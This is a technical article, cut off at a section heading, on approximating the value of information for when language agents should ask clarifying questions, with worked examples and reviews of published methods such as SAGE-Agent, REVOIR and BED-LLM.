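# Approximating the expected value of information in language agents by sampling interpretations

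## What a clarifying question is worth

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a user, such as editing files or booking travel. Users' requests often leave out important details. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book a flight to London", which doesn't mention a budget, a departure time or layovers. The agent can act on its best guess or first ask the user a clarifying question. A wrong guess can do damage, but answering a question takes the user time and effort.

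Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard way to decide whether a question is worth asking. The value of information (VOI) of a question is the expected value of acting after hearing the answer minus that of acting now. If the VOI is larger than the value lost by asking, the agent should ask.

The method is much older than language models. Raiffa and Schlaifer developed it in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for people who could pay for a statistical sample before deciding. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) stressed that the value of resolving an uncertainty depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities.

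### The decision rule

Raiffa and Schlaifer start from a list of possible acts, states of the world and experiments, along with each experiment's possible outcomes. For an agent given an ambiguous request, the state of the world is what the user meant, an experiment is a question, and an outcome is an answer.

An interpretation, written $\theta$, is one specific thing the user might mean. The agent's belief $b$ assigns a probability $b(\theta)$ to each interpretation, and these probabilities add up to 1. The utility $U(\theta,a)$ is a number for how well action $a$ serves a user who meant $\theta$. An agent that has to act at once does best to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which gives the value of acting now:

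$$V(b)=\max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

Now suppose the agent asks question $q$ and receives answer $y$. It revises its belief to $b_y$, giving more weight to the interpretations under which that answer was likely, and then picks the best action under the revised belief, worth $V(b_y)$. Before asking, the agent does not know which answer will come, so it averages over all of them:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b).$$

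Here $p(y\mid q,b)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given the agent's current beliefs. Raiffa and Schlaifer call this kind of calculation preposterior analysis because it evaluates an experiment before anyone runs it.

Net VOI is $\mathrm{VOI}(q)-c$, where $c$ is the penalty for asking. In Dong and colleagues' version, the agent computes net VOI for every candidate question and asks the one with the highest value if that value is positive. Otherwise it acts. After each answer, it repeats the calculation from the revised belief.

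The subtraction makes sense only if utility and cost are measured in the same unit. Raiffa and Schlaifer give the example of a clinic director who must decide whether to adopt a new drug. The number of patients cured can measure both the result of the decision and the cost of further trials, because a trial also affects how many of its own patients recover. For an agent, the cost is mostly the user's time and attention, and someone has to express it on the same scale as the quality of the finished task.

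The value of information is defined in different ways, which can cause confusion. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses "VoI" for the expected value after the answer, without subtracting the value of acting now. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* traces an older difference to the founders of the subject. Raiffa and Schlaifer measured the expected increase in utility, while Howard measured the most that a decision maker should pay for the information. These two measures are equal when utility is linear in the unit of payment, as it is in the example that follows.

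### A worked example

A user tells an agent to "clear out the old reports". The agent considers three interpretations: delete them all (probability 0.5), archive them (0.4), or delete only the duplicates (0.1). Each column below is an interpretation, and each row is an action the agent might take.

| Action | Meant "delete all" (0.5) | Meant "archive" (0.4) | Meant "delete duplicates" (0.1) | Expected utility |
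|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all | 10 | −20 | −20 | −5.0 |
| Archive | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7.4 |
| Delete duplicates | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 |

The best action now is to archive, which has an expected utility of $0.5\times6+0.4\times10+0.1\times4=7.4$. Deleting everything is the worst choice, even though it matches the most likely interpretation, because half the time it destroys files the user wanted.

Suppose the agent could ask, "Do you need any of them kept?" A user who meant "delete all" would say no, and a user who meant either of the other two would say yes. Each answer therefore has probability 0.5.

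- After "no", the agent knows that the user wants everything deleted. It deletes everything, for a utility of 10.
- After "yes", the belief becomes 0.8 for "archive" and 0.2 for "delete duplicates". Archiving is worth $0.8\times10+0.2\times4=8.8$, deleting the duplicates 3.6 and deleting everything −20. The agent archives.

The expected value after the answer is $0.5\times10+0.5\times8.8=9.4$, so the VOI is $9.4-7.4=2.0$. If the penalty for asking a question is 1, net VOI is 1.0 and the agent should ask. If the penalty is 3, net VOI is −1.0 and the agent should archive the reports without asking.

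If each question carries a penalty of 1, the agent asks another after a "yes". It is still unsure between archiving and deleting duplicates, and a question that separated the two would raise the value from 8.8 to 10, a gain of 1.2, which is slightly more than the penalty.

A simple confidence threshold cannot reproduce this result because it ignores the stakes. Let $p$ be the probability of "delete all", and let the other two interpretations share the rest in the same 4-to-1 ratio. Archiving is the best action until $p$ reaches about 0.88, and up to that point the question about keeping reports is worth $4p$. Above it, deletion is the best action and the question is worth $28.8(1-p)$. An agent that is 95% sure the user wants everything deleted is about to do something irreversible. It should still ask, since the question is worth 1.44 and the penalty for asking is 1. An agent that gives "delete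 all" only a 20% chance would archive, which is reversible. It should skip the question, which is worth only 0.8, even though its most likely interpretation (archiving) has a probability of just 64%.

The formula also treats the action as final. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for users who correct the agent after it has acted, which makes acting now more attractive. Suppose that archiving is easy to undo and that the user will correct any mistake, which reduces the value by 1. Archiving at once is then worth 10 if it was correct and 9 otherwise, or 9.4 on average. Asking first also reduces the value by 1 and, with the same opportunity for correction afterwards, is worth 8.9 on average, so the question is no longer worth asking, as it was when the action was final.

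### Perfect information and the information in one answer

An agent that could read the user's mind would choose the best action under every interpretation. In the example that is worth 10 each time, so perfect information is worth $10-7.4=2.6$. In general, the expected value of perfect information is

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\max_a U(\theta,a)-V(b).$$

de Neufville, in *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, treats this quantity as the upper bound on what any information can be worth. It is useful as a first check because it requires no questions and no answers. At a cost of 3, the agent with the old reports need not think about how to phrase anything: no question, however clever, can be worth more than 2.6.

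Raiffa and Schlaifer derive the same number from regret, or opportunity loss, which is the gap between an action's utility and that of the best action given the truth. For archiving, the losses are 4, 0 and 6 under the three interpretations, with an expected value of 2.6. If the answer to the question about keeping reports is "no", no loss remains. If it is "yes", the expected loss is 1.2, since archiving is still wrong in one case out of five. The average over the two answers is 0.6, so the VOI is 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0.

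Real answers usually give imperfect information, which can be of two kinds. Hironaka, Giles and colleagues (2019) distinguish these kinds for medical decisions in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of the expected value of sample information*. Partial perfect information reveals some of the unknown quantities exactly and nothing directly about the others, as when a traveller gives a departure date but no budget. Sample information is a noisy observation whose distribution depends on the true values but which does not determine them. A user who misreads the question, or forgets that one of the reports is still needed, gives sample information.

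Noisy answers can remove most of a question's value. Suppose that the user with the old reports gives the wrong answer one time in ten, whatever they meant. After "no", the probability of "delete all" is 0.9 instead of 1, and deleting everything is worth 7 instead of 10. After "yes", archiving is worth 8.52. The average is 7.76, so the VOI drops from 2.0 to 0.36. This is less than the penalty of 1 for asking, so the agent should no longer ask. With an error rate above about 12%, the question is worth nothing, because even after a "no" the risk is too high for the agent to delete anything. The answer would still shift the agent's belief, which counts as information gain, but it could not change what the agent does.

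### Why the exact value is never negative

Before costs, the exact VOI of a question can be zero but never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Suppose it decides to archive the reports whatever the user replies. With reliable answers, archiving is worth 6 after "no" and 8.8 after "yes", which averages 7.4, the same as archiving without asking. Choosing the best action after each answer must therefore be worth at least 7.4 on average.

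In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the general proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Skyrms finds a form of the theorem in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a sketch of it in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The proof compares an agent that acts now, choosing one action and getting its average value over all the answers it might have heard, with an agent that asks first, choosing the best action for each answer before the values are averaged. Schwarz summarizes the step in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* by saying that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima. The two are equal when a single action is best after every possible answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that an assistant gains nothing by asking if it does not adapt its action to what it hears.

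The proof requires the same actions to be available, with the same utilities, before and after the question. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure it is, which uses it up. In Schwarz's example, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first find out who the villain is. Knowing this would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers to choose without finding out.

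An agent can face the same difficulty while it waits for a reply. If every fare rises by the same amount in the meantime, the designer can add the increase to the cost of asking, and the theorem still holds. If the best flight sells out, one of the actions is no longer available, and even a free question can leave the user worse off.

The agent must also update coherently, meaning that the beliefs it would hold after each answer, weighted by the probabilities of those answers, must average to its current belief. It must then choose the best action under its updated belief. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, so the answer need not be clear-cut. But the agent needs a single set of probabilities. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) found that for decision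 makers with ambiguous beliefs, the value of information may be negative, depending on their attitude to ambiguity.

Coherence is the condition that a language model can most easily break. Dong and colleagues obtain the revised belief by adding a simulated question and answer to the conversation and prompting the model to estimate the probabilities again. Nothing in that step forces the new estimates to average back to the old ones. Suppose that in the reports example the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, and estimates the probability of "delete all" as 0.85 after "no" and 0.25 after "yes". These estimates average 0.55, but the original estimate was 0.5. Archiving is the best action in both cases, worth 6.42 and 8.1, and the computed VOI is −0.14. A negative VOI before any cost is subtracted is a sign of an error in the estimate.

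## Why the exact calculation fails in open-ended language, and the sampled version in outline

The example of the old reports was easy to calculate because it came with a complete table of utilities. A real request comes with no table. Written out in full, the net VOI of the best question is

$$\max_q\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,\max_a\sum_\theta b_y(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)-c\Big]-V(b).$$

When interpretations, questions, answers and actions are all free text, nobody can compute the expected value of information exactly. An agent can only approximate it from a small sample of each.

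### The formula term by term

The innermost sum runs over everything the user might mean. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that the number of possible sentences grows exponentially with their length. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can produce about $10^{94}$ different sequences of 20 tokens. Most of these are nonsense, but no procedure can pick out the sensible readings of "clear out the old reports" and confirm that none is missing.

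Each interpretation also needs a probability, $b(\theta)$. A language model assigns a probability to any string of text, but this can understate the probability of the string's meaning, because one meaning can have many wordings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0.94 (using natural logarithms) if these count as three answers, but only 0.33 if the first two count as one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes the same effect in multiple-choice tasks, where wordings such as "computer" and "PC" split a fixed amount of probability, so a correct answer with many wordings can get a lower probability than a wrong answer with only one.

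This splitting doesn't affect the exact formula, because two wordings of "archive them" have the same utility under every action and their probabilities add up in the sum. It can cause errors when the agent keeps only some of the strings. Suppose the model spreads the 0.4 for "archive" evenly over eight wordings and has one wording for each of the other two interpretations. If the agent keeps the three most probable strings, it has "delete all" at 0.5, "delete duplicates" at 0.1 and one wording of "archive" at 0.05. If the user then says that some reports must be kept, the agent considers "delete duplicates" twice as likely as "archive". It therefore deletes the duplicates, although archiving was a much better action under the full belief.

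String probabilities also depend on factors unrelated to meaning. Longer sequences tend to have lower probabilities, so an interpretation that takes more words to state is at a disadvantage. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention typos as another such factor.

Grouping strings by meaning removes part of the problem. Kuhn and colleagues merge two answers if each implies the other in context. Against 300 hand-labelled cases, their automatic classifier was 92.7% accurate on a set of trivia questions and 95.5% accurate on a set of questions about short passages. Interpretations of a task are harder to group than short answers because they can overlap. The formula requires exactly one interpretation to be true, but "archive the reports" and "archive the reports and tell the team" are neither equivalent nor mutually exclusive.

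To revise its belief after an answer, the agent needs a prior (its probabilities before the answer) and a likelihood (the probability of the answer under each interpretation). Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$b_y(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,p(y\mid q,\theta).$$

A language model will supply numbers for both, but they may be inconsistent with each other. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that the order of sampling matters. Drawing an interpretation first, and then an answer with that interpretation in the prompt, generally gives a different joint distribution from drawing the answer first and then the interpretation. The two orders agree by definition for a true probability distribution. Because they generally disagree for a language model, the designer has to choose which of the model's distributions to use.

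Choudhury and colleagues found that models' priors put far too much probability on a few hypotheses, even with careful prompting and settings that make the output more random. Updating by adding each answer to the prompt takes little compute, but GPT-4o regularly proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the conversation grew. A full Bayesian update would use the answers consistently but would require a prohibitive number of model calls.

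Answers and questions are open-ended too. A free-text reply could be almost any sentence, and the exact calculation would need a revised belief for each one. Choudhury and colleagues consider it infeasible to search over all possible questions, so they have the model propose a few candidates. For an agent that writes emails or code, the set of actions is just as large.

The operations are also nested. For each question, the agent has to find the best action for each answer, then average over the answers. Even with only ten interpretations, five questions, four answers to each and five newly proposed actions after each answer, the agent needs $5\times4\times5\times10=1{,}000$ utility estimates to decide whether to ask one question. If it chooses from the same five actions throughout, it needs only 50, because it can reuse the same table of estimates for every question and answer.

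If the agent can ask more than one question, it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). This is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the true state stays hidden and each observation gives some evidence about it. The hidden state is what the user means, and the observations are the answers. The value of a belief becomes

$$W(b)=\max\Big\{V(b),\ \max_q\Big[\sum_y p(y\mid q,b)\,W(b_y)-c\Big]\Big\}.$$

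$W$ appears on both sides of the equation, so the agent cannot value its first question without valuing every question that might follow. With five questions and four answers to each, there are 20 branches after one turn, 400 after two and 8,000 after three. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that exact planning is intractable and that existing POMDP solvers do not apply to natural language. Like Dong and colleagues, they use one-step lookahead, which replaces $W(b_y)$ with $V(b_y)$ and so treats each question as the last.

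### Large sums, unknown probabilities and missing interpretations

More computing power helps with only some of these problems. It helps when there are too many cases to add up, since an agent can estimate an average from random draws. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of draws and the spread of the values, not on the size of the set. In the reports example, the utility of archiving has a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 2.2. With ten draws from the belief, the standard error of the estimated mean is about 0.7, and it would be the same for three million interpretations with the same spread.

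But the draws have to come from the right distribution, and nobody has specified one. We have no record of how often people who say "clear out the old reports" mean "archive them". If the model that generates the draws is overconfident, taking a thousand of them makes the estimate precise but doesn't make it correct.

An interpretation that the agent never thought of is even harder to handle. Suppose the user wants the reports moved to a colleague's folder and this is not on the agent's list. Its probability is zero, and no answer can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability by the likelihood. The agent also values questions by simulating users who hold the interpretations on its list. None of these simulated users will mention the colleague, so a question that would bring up the colleague looks worthless. Such gaps are likely in small samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues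 (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate that if a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples should miss at least one meaning once there are more than four.

### Hardness in finite models

Some versions of the problem are difficult even with a complete list and known probabilities. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) studied agents that choose which of several variables to observe before making a decision. Each variable has finitely many values, and the agent knows the probabilities.

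In a naive Bayes model, a single hidden cause produces all the observations, which are otherwise independent. A user whose answers all follow from one interpretation fits this description. Krause and Guestrin proved that computing the VOI of a set of observations in such a model is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, for which no efficient method is known. Approximating the VOI to within any fixed factor is also hard, unless P = NP.

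The proof turns a formula into a decision problem in which the agent changes its action only when its observations correspond to a way of making the formula true. Krause and Guestrin scale the utilities so that the expected value equals the number of such ways, so any efficient method for computing the value would also count them efficiently.

The difficulty comes from combining observations. For one yes/no question and a small table, the calculation takes a few lines. But ten such questions have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, and thirty have more than a billion.

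Choosing which observations to make can be harder than valuing a given set. Krause and Guestrin show that picking the best set within a budget is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete for polytrees, which are networks of variables with no loops, even when the direction of the links is ignored. Computer scientists believe this class is significantly harder than #P, although ordinary probability calculations on polytrees are efficient. Finding the best plan that chooses each observation based on earlier ones is at least as hard on polytrees.

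The calculation is still hard without utilities. According to *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012), computing the remaining uncertainty after a set of observations is also #P-complete on polytrees.

Chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours, are an exception. Hourly temperature readings are an example. Krause and Guestrin's algorithm finds the best adaptive plan for a chain in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of variables. A clarifying conversation usually lacks this structure because every answer depends on the same hidden intent.

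An agent might instead pick the best single observation, then the next best, and so on. This greedy method guarantees about 63% of the best possible value if observations have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Krause and Guestrin prove that VOI lacks this property even in naive Bayes models, since it may take several observations to justify a change of action.

These are worst-case results, so they do not rule out an exact calculation for an agent with a dozen interpretations and two or three questions, if it has the probabilities.

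### Closing the spaces

A designer can make the calculation finite by restricting what the agent considers. Dong and colleagues limit the agent to yes/no and multiple-choice questions, so it needs only one revised belief per possible answer. Their experiments also use predefined questions and actions. In one experiment the agent chooses among 15 diseases, and in another it chooses among three flights.

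These restrictions make the table from the reports example possible again, but its probabilities still come from the language model. A closed question can also hide a missing interpretation. If the user wants the reports moved to a colleague's folder, neither answer to "delete or archive?" is correct. Adding a "neither" option would reveal the problem, but the agent would then have to come up with new interpretations.

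Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, also restrict the interpretations. Their SAGE-Agent acts by calling tools, which are software functions such as one that books a flight. Each tool has a schema that lists its parameters, the values each parameter can take (its domain), and which parameters are required. An interpretation is a tool together with a value for each of its required parameters.

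The schema also supplies the probabilities. The agent starts with no preference among tools and treats parameters as independent. The weight of a candidate call $c$ is a product over its parameters,

$$\pi(c)\propto\prod_j p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is 1 if the parameter has a value, one divided by the number of possible values if it is blank, and a tiny constant (0.0001 in the experiments) if it is blank and its domain is infinite. A booking that lacks only the cabin class, with three classes available, has a weight of 1/3 before normalization. If the user says "not business class", two classes remain and the weight rises to 1/2.

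Suri and colleagues score a question by what they call its expected value of perfect information:

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_c \pi(c\mid q,y)\Big]-\max_c\pi(c).$$

This is the VOI formula with a utility of 1 for exactly the right call and 0 for any other, so a call's expected utility is its probability. The answer gives perfect information only about the parameters in the question, so it is partial perfect information in the sense of the previous section.

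In practice, a question divides the candidates into groups $C_1,\dots,C_M$ that would give different answers. The probability of each group cancels out of the expectation, which leaves

$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_{c\in C_m}\pi(c)-\max_c\pi(c).$$

The question about keeping reports separates "delete all" from "archive" and "delete duplicates". Its value is $0.5+0.4-0.5=0.4$, because the answer raises the chance of a correct call from 50% to 90%.

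Suri and colleagues also claim that this quantity has diminishing returns, but their proof uses entropy in place of EVPI, and the claim fails in a small case. Suppose two yes/no parameters are blank and all four combinations are equally likely. Asking about one parameter raises the chance of a correct call from 0.25 to 0.5, a gain of 0.25. Asking about the other then raises it from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5.

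The cost of a question is

$$\mathrm{Cost}(q,t)=\lambda\sum_{j\in A(q)}n_j(t),$$

where $A(q)$ is the set of parameters the question is about and $n_j(t)$ is the number of earlier questions about parameter $j$. With $\lambda=0.5$, as in the main experiments, the first question about the cabin class is free and the second costs 0.5. The second is therefore worth asking only if it raises the chance of a correct call by more than 50 percentage points. This cost discourages repetition and does not measure the user's effort.

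Under a separate stopping rule, the agent acts instead of asking another question when the best question's net value falls below $\alpha$ times the probability of the best call, with $\alpha=0.1$. If the best call has a probability of 0.6, a question needs a net value of at least 0.06. Raising $\alpha$ makes the agent stop sooner, although the paper's advice on settings describes the opposite effect.

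Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, their own benchmark, which has 92 tools for documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files. A language model simulated the user. The table gives the results for ambiguous requests with GPT-4o as the agent's model. Coverage is the share of tool calls that matched the correct ones, including their parameters.

| Method | Coverage | Questions per task |
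|---|---|---|
| Prompted agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| The same, with the schemas in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Active Task Disambiguation (selects questions by information gain) | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

The paper reports a relative gain of 7–39%, which corresponds to 4 to 17 percentage points. Most of the 17-point gain over the basic agent may come from access to the schemas, since simply putting them in the prompt added 13 points. The scoring method more clearly reduced the number of questions, which fell by almost half. With a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, the lead in coverage over the best alternative was only 2 points. SAGE-Agent also asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained all the information it needed.

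The redundancy cost accounts for part of the reduction in questions. In a test on 70 requests of each type, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 cut the number of questions by 18% for ambiguous requests and 27% for complete ones. Accuracy changed by less than 3%.

The EVPI calculation that Suri and colleagues describe as exact is exact only for the candidate calls being considered. A language model proposes those calls and writes five questions about the blanks. If the model fills in a date that the user never gave, the calculation treats the date as certain, so the agent has no reason to ask about it.

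The schema and the utility impose other limits. The text of an email has an infinite domain, so a blank message gets the same tiny constant whether its content is obvious from the conversation or completely open. Assigning equal probabilities leaves out what the agent may know about the user, such as a habit of flying economy. Assuming independence leaves out links between parameters, such as a low budget making a cheap cabin more likely. The calculation also cannot include a wish that no tool parameter represents, such as keeping the reports until an audit is over.

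The all-or-nothing utility also leaves out the stakes. In the reports example, an agent that had to act immediately would choose the most probable call and delete everything instead of archiving.

### The sampled procedure

For requests that do not fit a schema, the agent can keep the interpretations in ordinary language and work with a few of them. Let $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ be the sampled interpretations, with weights $w_n$, and let $A$ now be a short list of actions. For each question, the agent considers $K$ possible replies with probabilities $p_k$. The weights after reply $k$ are $w_n^{(k)}$. The value score $\hat U(\theta_n,a)$ is a language model's estimate of how well an action would serve an interpretation. The estimated VOI is

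$$\widehat{\mathrm{VOI}}(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\max_{a\in A}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n^{(k)}\,\hat U(\theta_n,a)-\max_{a\in A}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,\hat U(\theta_n,a).$$

The steps below follow the algorithm of Dong and colleagues, extended to interpretations and actions that a language model proposes.

1. **Propose and weight interpretations.** A language model lists specific things the user might mean and gives each a weight. The agent scores its possible actions against them to find the value of acting now.
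2. **Propose questions.** The model writes a small set of questions that could separate the interpretations.
3. **Simulate answers.** For each question, the agent prompts an internal user model, a language model that predicts how a user with a given interpretation would reply. Averaging the predictions over the current weights gives the probability of each reply.
4. **Re-estimate and choose actions.** After each simulated reply, the agent revises the weights and finds the best action. It then averages the values of these actions, using the probabilities of the replies.
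5. **Compare net values.** The agent subtracts the value of acting now and the cost of asking, then applies the usual rule to the best question. If it asks, it updates its belief with the real user's answer and returns to step 2. It also stops and acts once it reaches a fixed limit on questions.

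## Sampling and weighting interpretations

The first step of the sampled procedure limits all the others. The agent can't use an interpretation missing from its list to simulate answers or score actions, and a wrong weight can make it ask an unnecessary question or act when it should have asked.

Four methods show the main ways to build this belief. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the designer supplies the list of interpretations and the model only assigns probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent, REVOIR, has a model propose five interpretations and score each one. BED-LLM, from Choudhury and colleagues, generates larger batches, discards interpretations that contradict the user's earlier answers, and weights the rest equally. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) samples finished solutions to the task and treats each one as something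 the user might want.

### Four ways to build a belief

When REVOIR has to answer an ambiguous question, it builds its belief as follows:

1. One call to the model asks for up to five interpretations, ranked by plausibility. Each must imply a different answer to the user's question, and the model should merge any two that the same answer would satisfy.
2. For each interpretation, a further call asks how consistent the user's replies are with it, on a scale from 0 to 10. A 10 means that all the replies fit strongly, a 5 that they are neutral, and a 0 that at least one contradicts it.
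3. The program divides each score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. After the next reply, the model sees the conversation and the old weighted list. It can keep, refine or drop interpretations and add new ones, and then the scoring starts again.

The last step can address the problem, described earlier, that Bayes' rule can never raise the probability of an interpretation that is not on the list. For example, if the user mentions a colleague's folder, REVOIR can add "move the reports there" to the list at the next turn.

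Suppose the agent with the old reports has asked whether the user needs any of them kept, and the user has said yes. "Archive" and "delete duplicates" both fit this reply and score 10, while "delete all" contradicts it and scores 0. The weights become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Bayes' rule gave 0.8, 0.2 and 0, because archiving was four times as likely as deleting duplicates before the reply. The scores measure only how well each interpretation fits the replies, so an unusual interpretation can score as highly as a common one. With equal weights, the agent values archiving at 7 instead of 8.8, and a follow-up question that would separate the two interpretations at 3 instead of 1.2. If asking carries a penalty of 2, the agent will ask the question, even though its value under Bayes' rule is less than the penalty.

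The formula that converts scores to weights, which the scoring model is not shown, also matters, because the same two scores can produce a mild preference or near certainty. If the program divides each score by the total, an interpretation that fits strongly (a score of 10) gets only twice the weight of one that the replies neither support nor contradict (a score of 5), however decisive the evidence. In their household experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead convert the scores of whole preference profiles with a softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the exponential of its score. Applied directly to scores of 10 and 5, a softmax gives a ratio of about 148 to 1.

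Dong and colleagues' agent receives a list of possibilities, such as 100 animals or 15 diseases, so it does not have to propose any itself. It prompts the model for a probability for each item. The model can consider how common each possibility is as well as what the user has said, and it can give an item a probability of 2%. However, the designer must know the possibilities in advance. Because the correct animal is always on the list, these experiments cannot show what happens when an agent fails to think of it.

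BED-LLM generates its own list of candidates. Choudhury and colleagues tested it mainly on 20 Questions, a game in which one player thinks of an animal, a celebrity or a thing and the other tries to identify it by asking yes/no questions. The model writes many candidates in a single response, so each one is conditioned on the earlier ones. Choudhury and colleagues prompt the model to look for features that the answers so far have left open and to vary the candidates along those features.

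The program then checks each new candidate against every earlier answer. The model estimates how probable each answer would have been if the candidate were correct, and the program rejects the candidate if any of these probabilities is below 0.2. It checks candidates that survived the previous turn only against the newest answer. If it has fewer than 15 candidates, it repeats the cycle up to three times. It removes duplicates and gives the remaining candidates equal weights.

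This filter treats evidence as all-or-nothing. A candidate that gave the user's answer a probability of 0.25 keeps the same weight as one that made the answer certain, although Bayes' rule would favour the second by 4 to 1. The filter can also discard the true interpretation. If a user answers wrongly one time in ten, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.1 under the true interpretation, which is below the threshold. If the model proposes that interpretation again, the filter rejects it again, because new candidates must pass all the earlier checks. With such a user in the reports example, a "no" should leave a 10% chance that some reports are still needed. Filtering reduces that chance to zero, so the agent values deleting everything at 10 instead of 7.

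Kobalczyk and colleagues use the request "write a function to search for an item in a list" as an example. One solution returns true or false, another returns the item's position, and a third returns every position where it occurs. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions that meet its stated requirements would be unacceptable to the user. Each time the user answers a question, the answer adds a requirement and the agent samples a new set of solutions.

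Solutions are often easier to check than interpretations. If the requirements include test cases, the agent can run a program to see whether it passes. Without such tests, the model has to check its own work. In Kobalczyk and colleagues' version of 20 Questions, the model checks its list of animals twice against the answers so far and replaces any that don't fit until it has 20.

Many different programs do the same thing. Suppose 15 of 20 sampled programs return a position and five return true or false. Weighting the samples equally gives the first interpretation a probability of 75%, even if the model wrote more of those programs only because there are more ways to write them. For this reason, Choudhury and colleagues suggest that an agent clarifying a coding request should track uncertainty about the program's output, not its text. Samples can also differ because the model makes mistakes.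 Kobalczyk and colleagues note that a model can be very uncertain about an unambiguous task.

| Method | Source of interpretations | Weights | After an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | The designer's list | Probabilities stated by the model | The model states new probabilities for the same list |
| REVOIR | Five proposed in one call | Consistency scores, normalized | The model revises the list and scores it again |
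| BED-LLM | Diverse batches, at least 15 sought in 20 Questions | Equal | The program removes contradicted candidates and adds new ones |
| Kobalczyk and colleagues | Sampled solutions, 20 in their animal game | Equal | The model samples new solutions under the added requirement |

### Token probabilities and equal weights

An agent could also weight an interpretation by the probability that the model assigns to its text, using token log-probabilities. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid these because they also reflect length and typos. If a longer wording of the same interpretation adds ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, it is about a thousand times less probable than the shorter one. A score from 0 to 10 avoids this length penalty, though it is much cruder.

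Kobalczyk and colleagues compared two versions of the agent in their animal game. Both chose questions by the same criterion, but one weighted the sampled animals by log-probability and the other weighted them equally. The version with equal weights was clearly better at leading the model to the right animal. They conclude that the model's own distribution has the wrong bias.

However, the test favours equal weights. Its 15 target animals were an arbitrary selection, so a common animal was no more likely than a rare one to be the answer. Choudhury and colleagues likewise chose their 100 animals for taxonomic variety, including the quokka and the blue dragon sea slug. Real users who make the same request presumably mean some things much more often than others, and equal weights discard that information.

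In the reports example, equal weights on the three interpretations reduce the estimated value of the first question from 2.0 to 1.33. With a penalty of 1.5 for asking, the agent would archive the reports without asking, even though the question's actual value exceeds the penalty. Equal weights can also make the estimate too high, as they did for the follow-up question above, so a designer cannot correct the error just by making the agent more or less willing to ask.

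### Updating the belief as the conversation grows

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared two ways to revise the weights. In batch rescoring, the model reads the whole conversation again after each message and gives every interpretation a new score. In incremental updating, the agent keeps a running total for each interpretation and adds a score for the new message:

$$\ell_n^{(t)}=\ell_n^{(t-1)}+s(\theta_n,m_t\mid h_{t-1}).$$

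Here $\ell_n^{(t)}$ is the logarithm of the unnormalized weight of interpretation $\theta_n$ after message $m_t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the earlier conversation, and $s$ is the score. The sum follows the form of Bayes' rule, since adding logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. When the agent replaces an interpretation, it has to score the new one against every message so far.

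With batch rescoring, the model can reconsider an early answer in light of a later one, but it may also overlook the early answer. Incremental updating preserves what each answer contributed but may count the same evidence twice. If a user says twice that some reports must stay, the second statement adds almost no information, but a scorer that rates it separately may give it as much weight as the first. The published prompt for incrementally scoring separate preferences includes an instruction to consider all of the user's responses, so early answers may count again at every turn.

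A model that rereads the conversation can still produce the contradictions mentioned earlier. In one of Choudhury and colleagues' games, two answers had established that the target was male and associated with civil rights or social justice. GPT-4o-mini's 15 candidates still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom the filter then removed. When Choudhury and colleagues dropped the filter and relied on the model's raw beliefs, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%.

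They suggest two reasons why models update poorly from the conversation alone. First, good questions are chosen to differ from one another, so the answers are hard to combine. Second, what one user wants has little to do with anything in the model's training data, so the model cannot rely on a familiar pattern.

### Whole profiles or separate preferences

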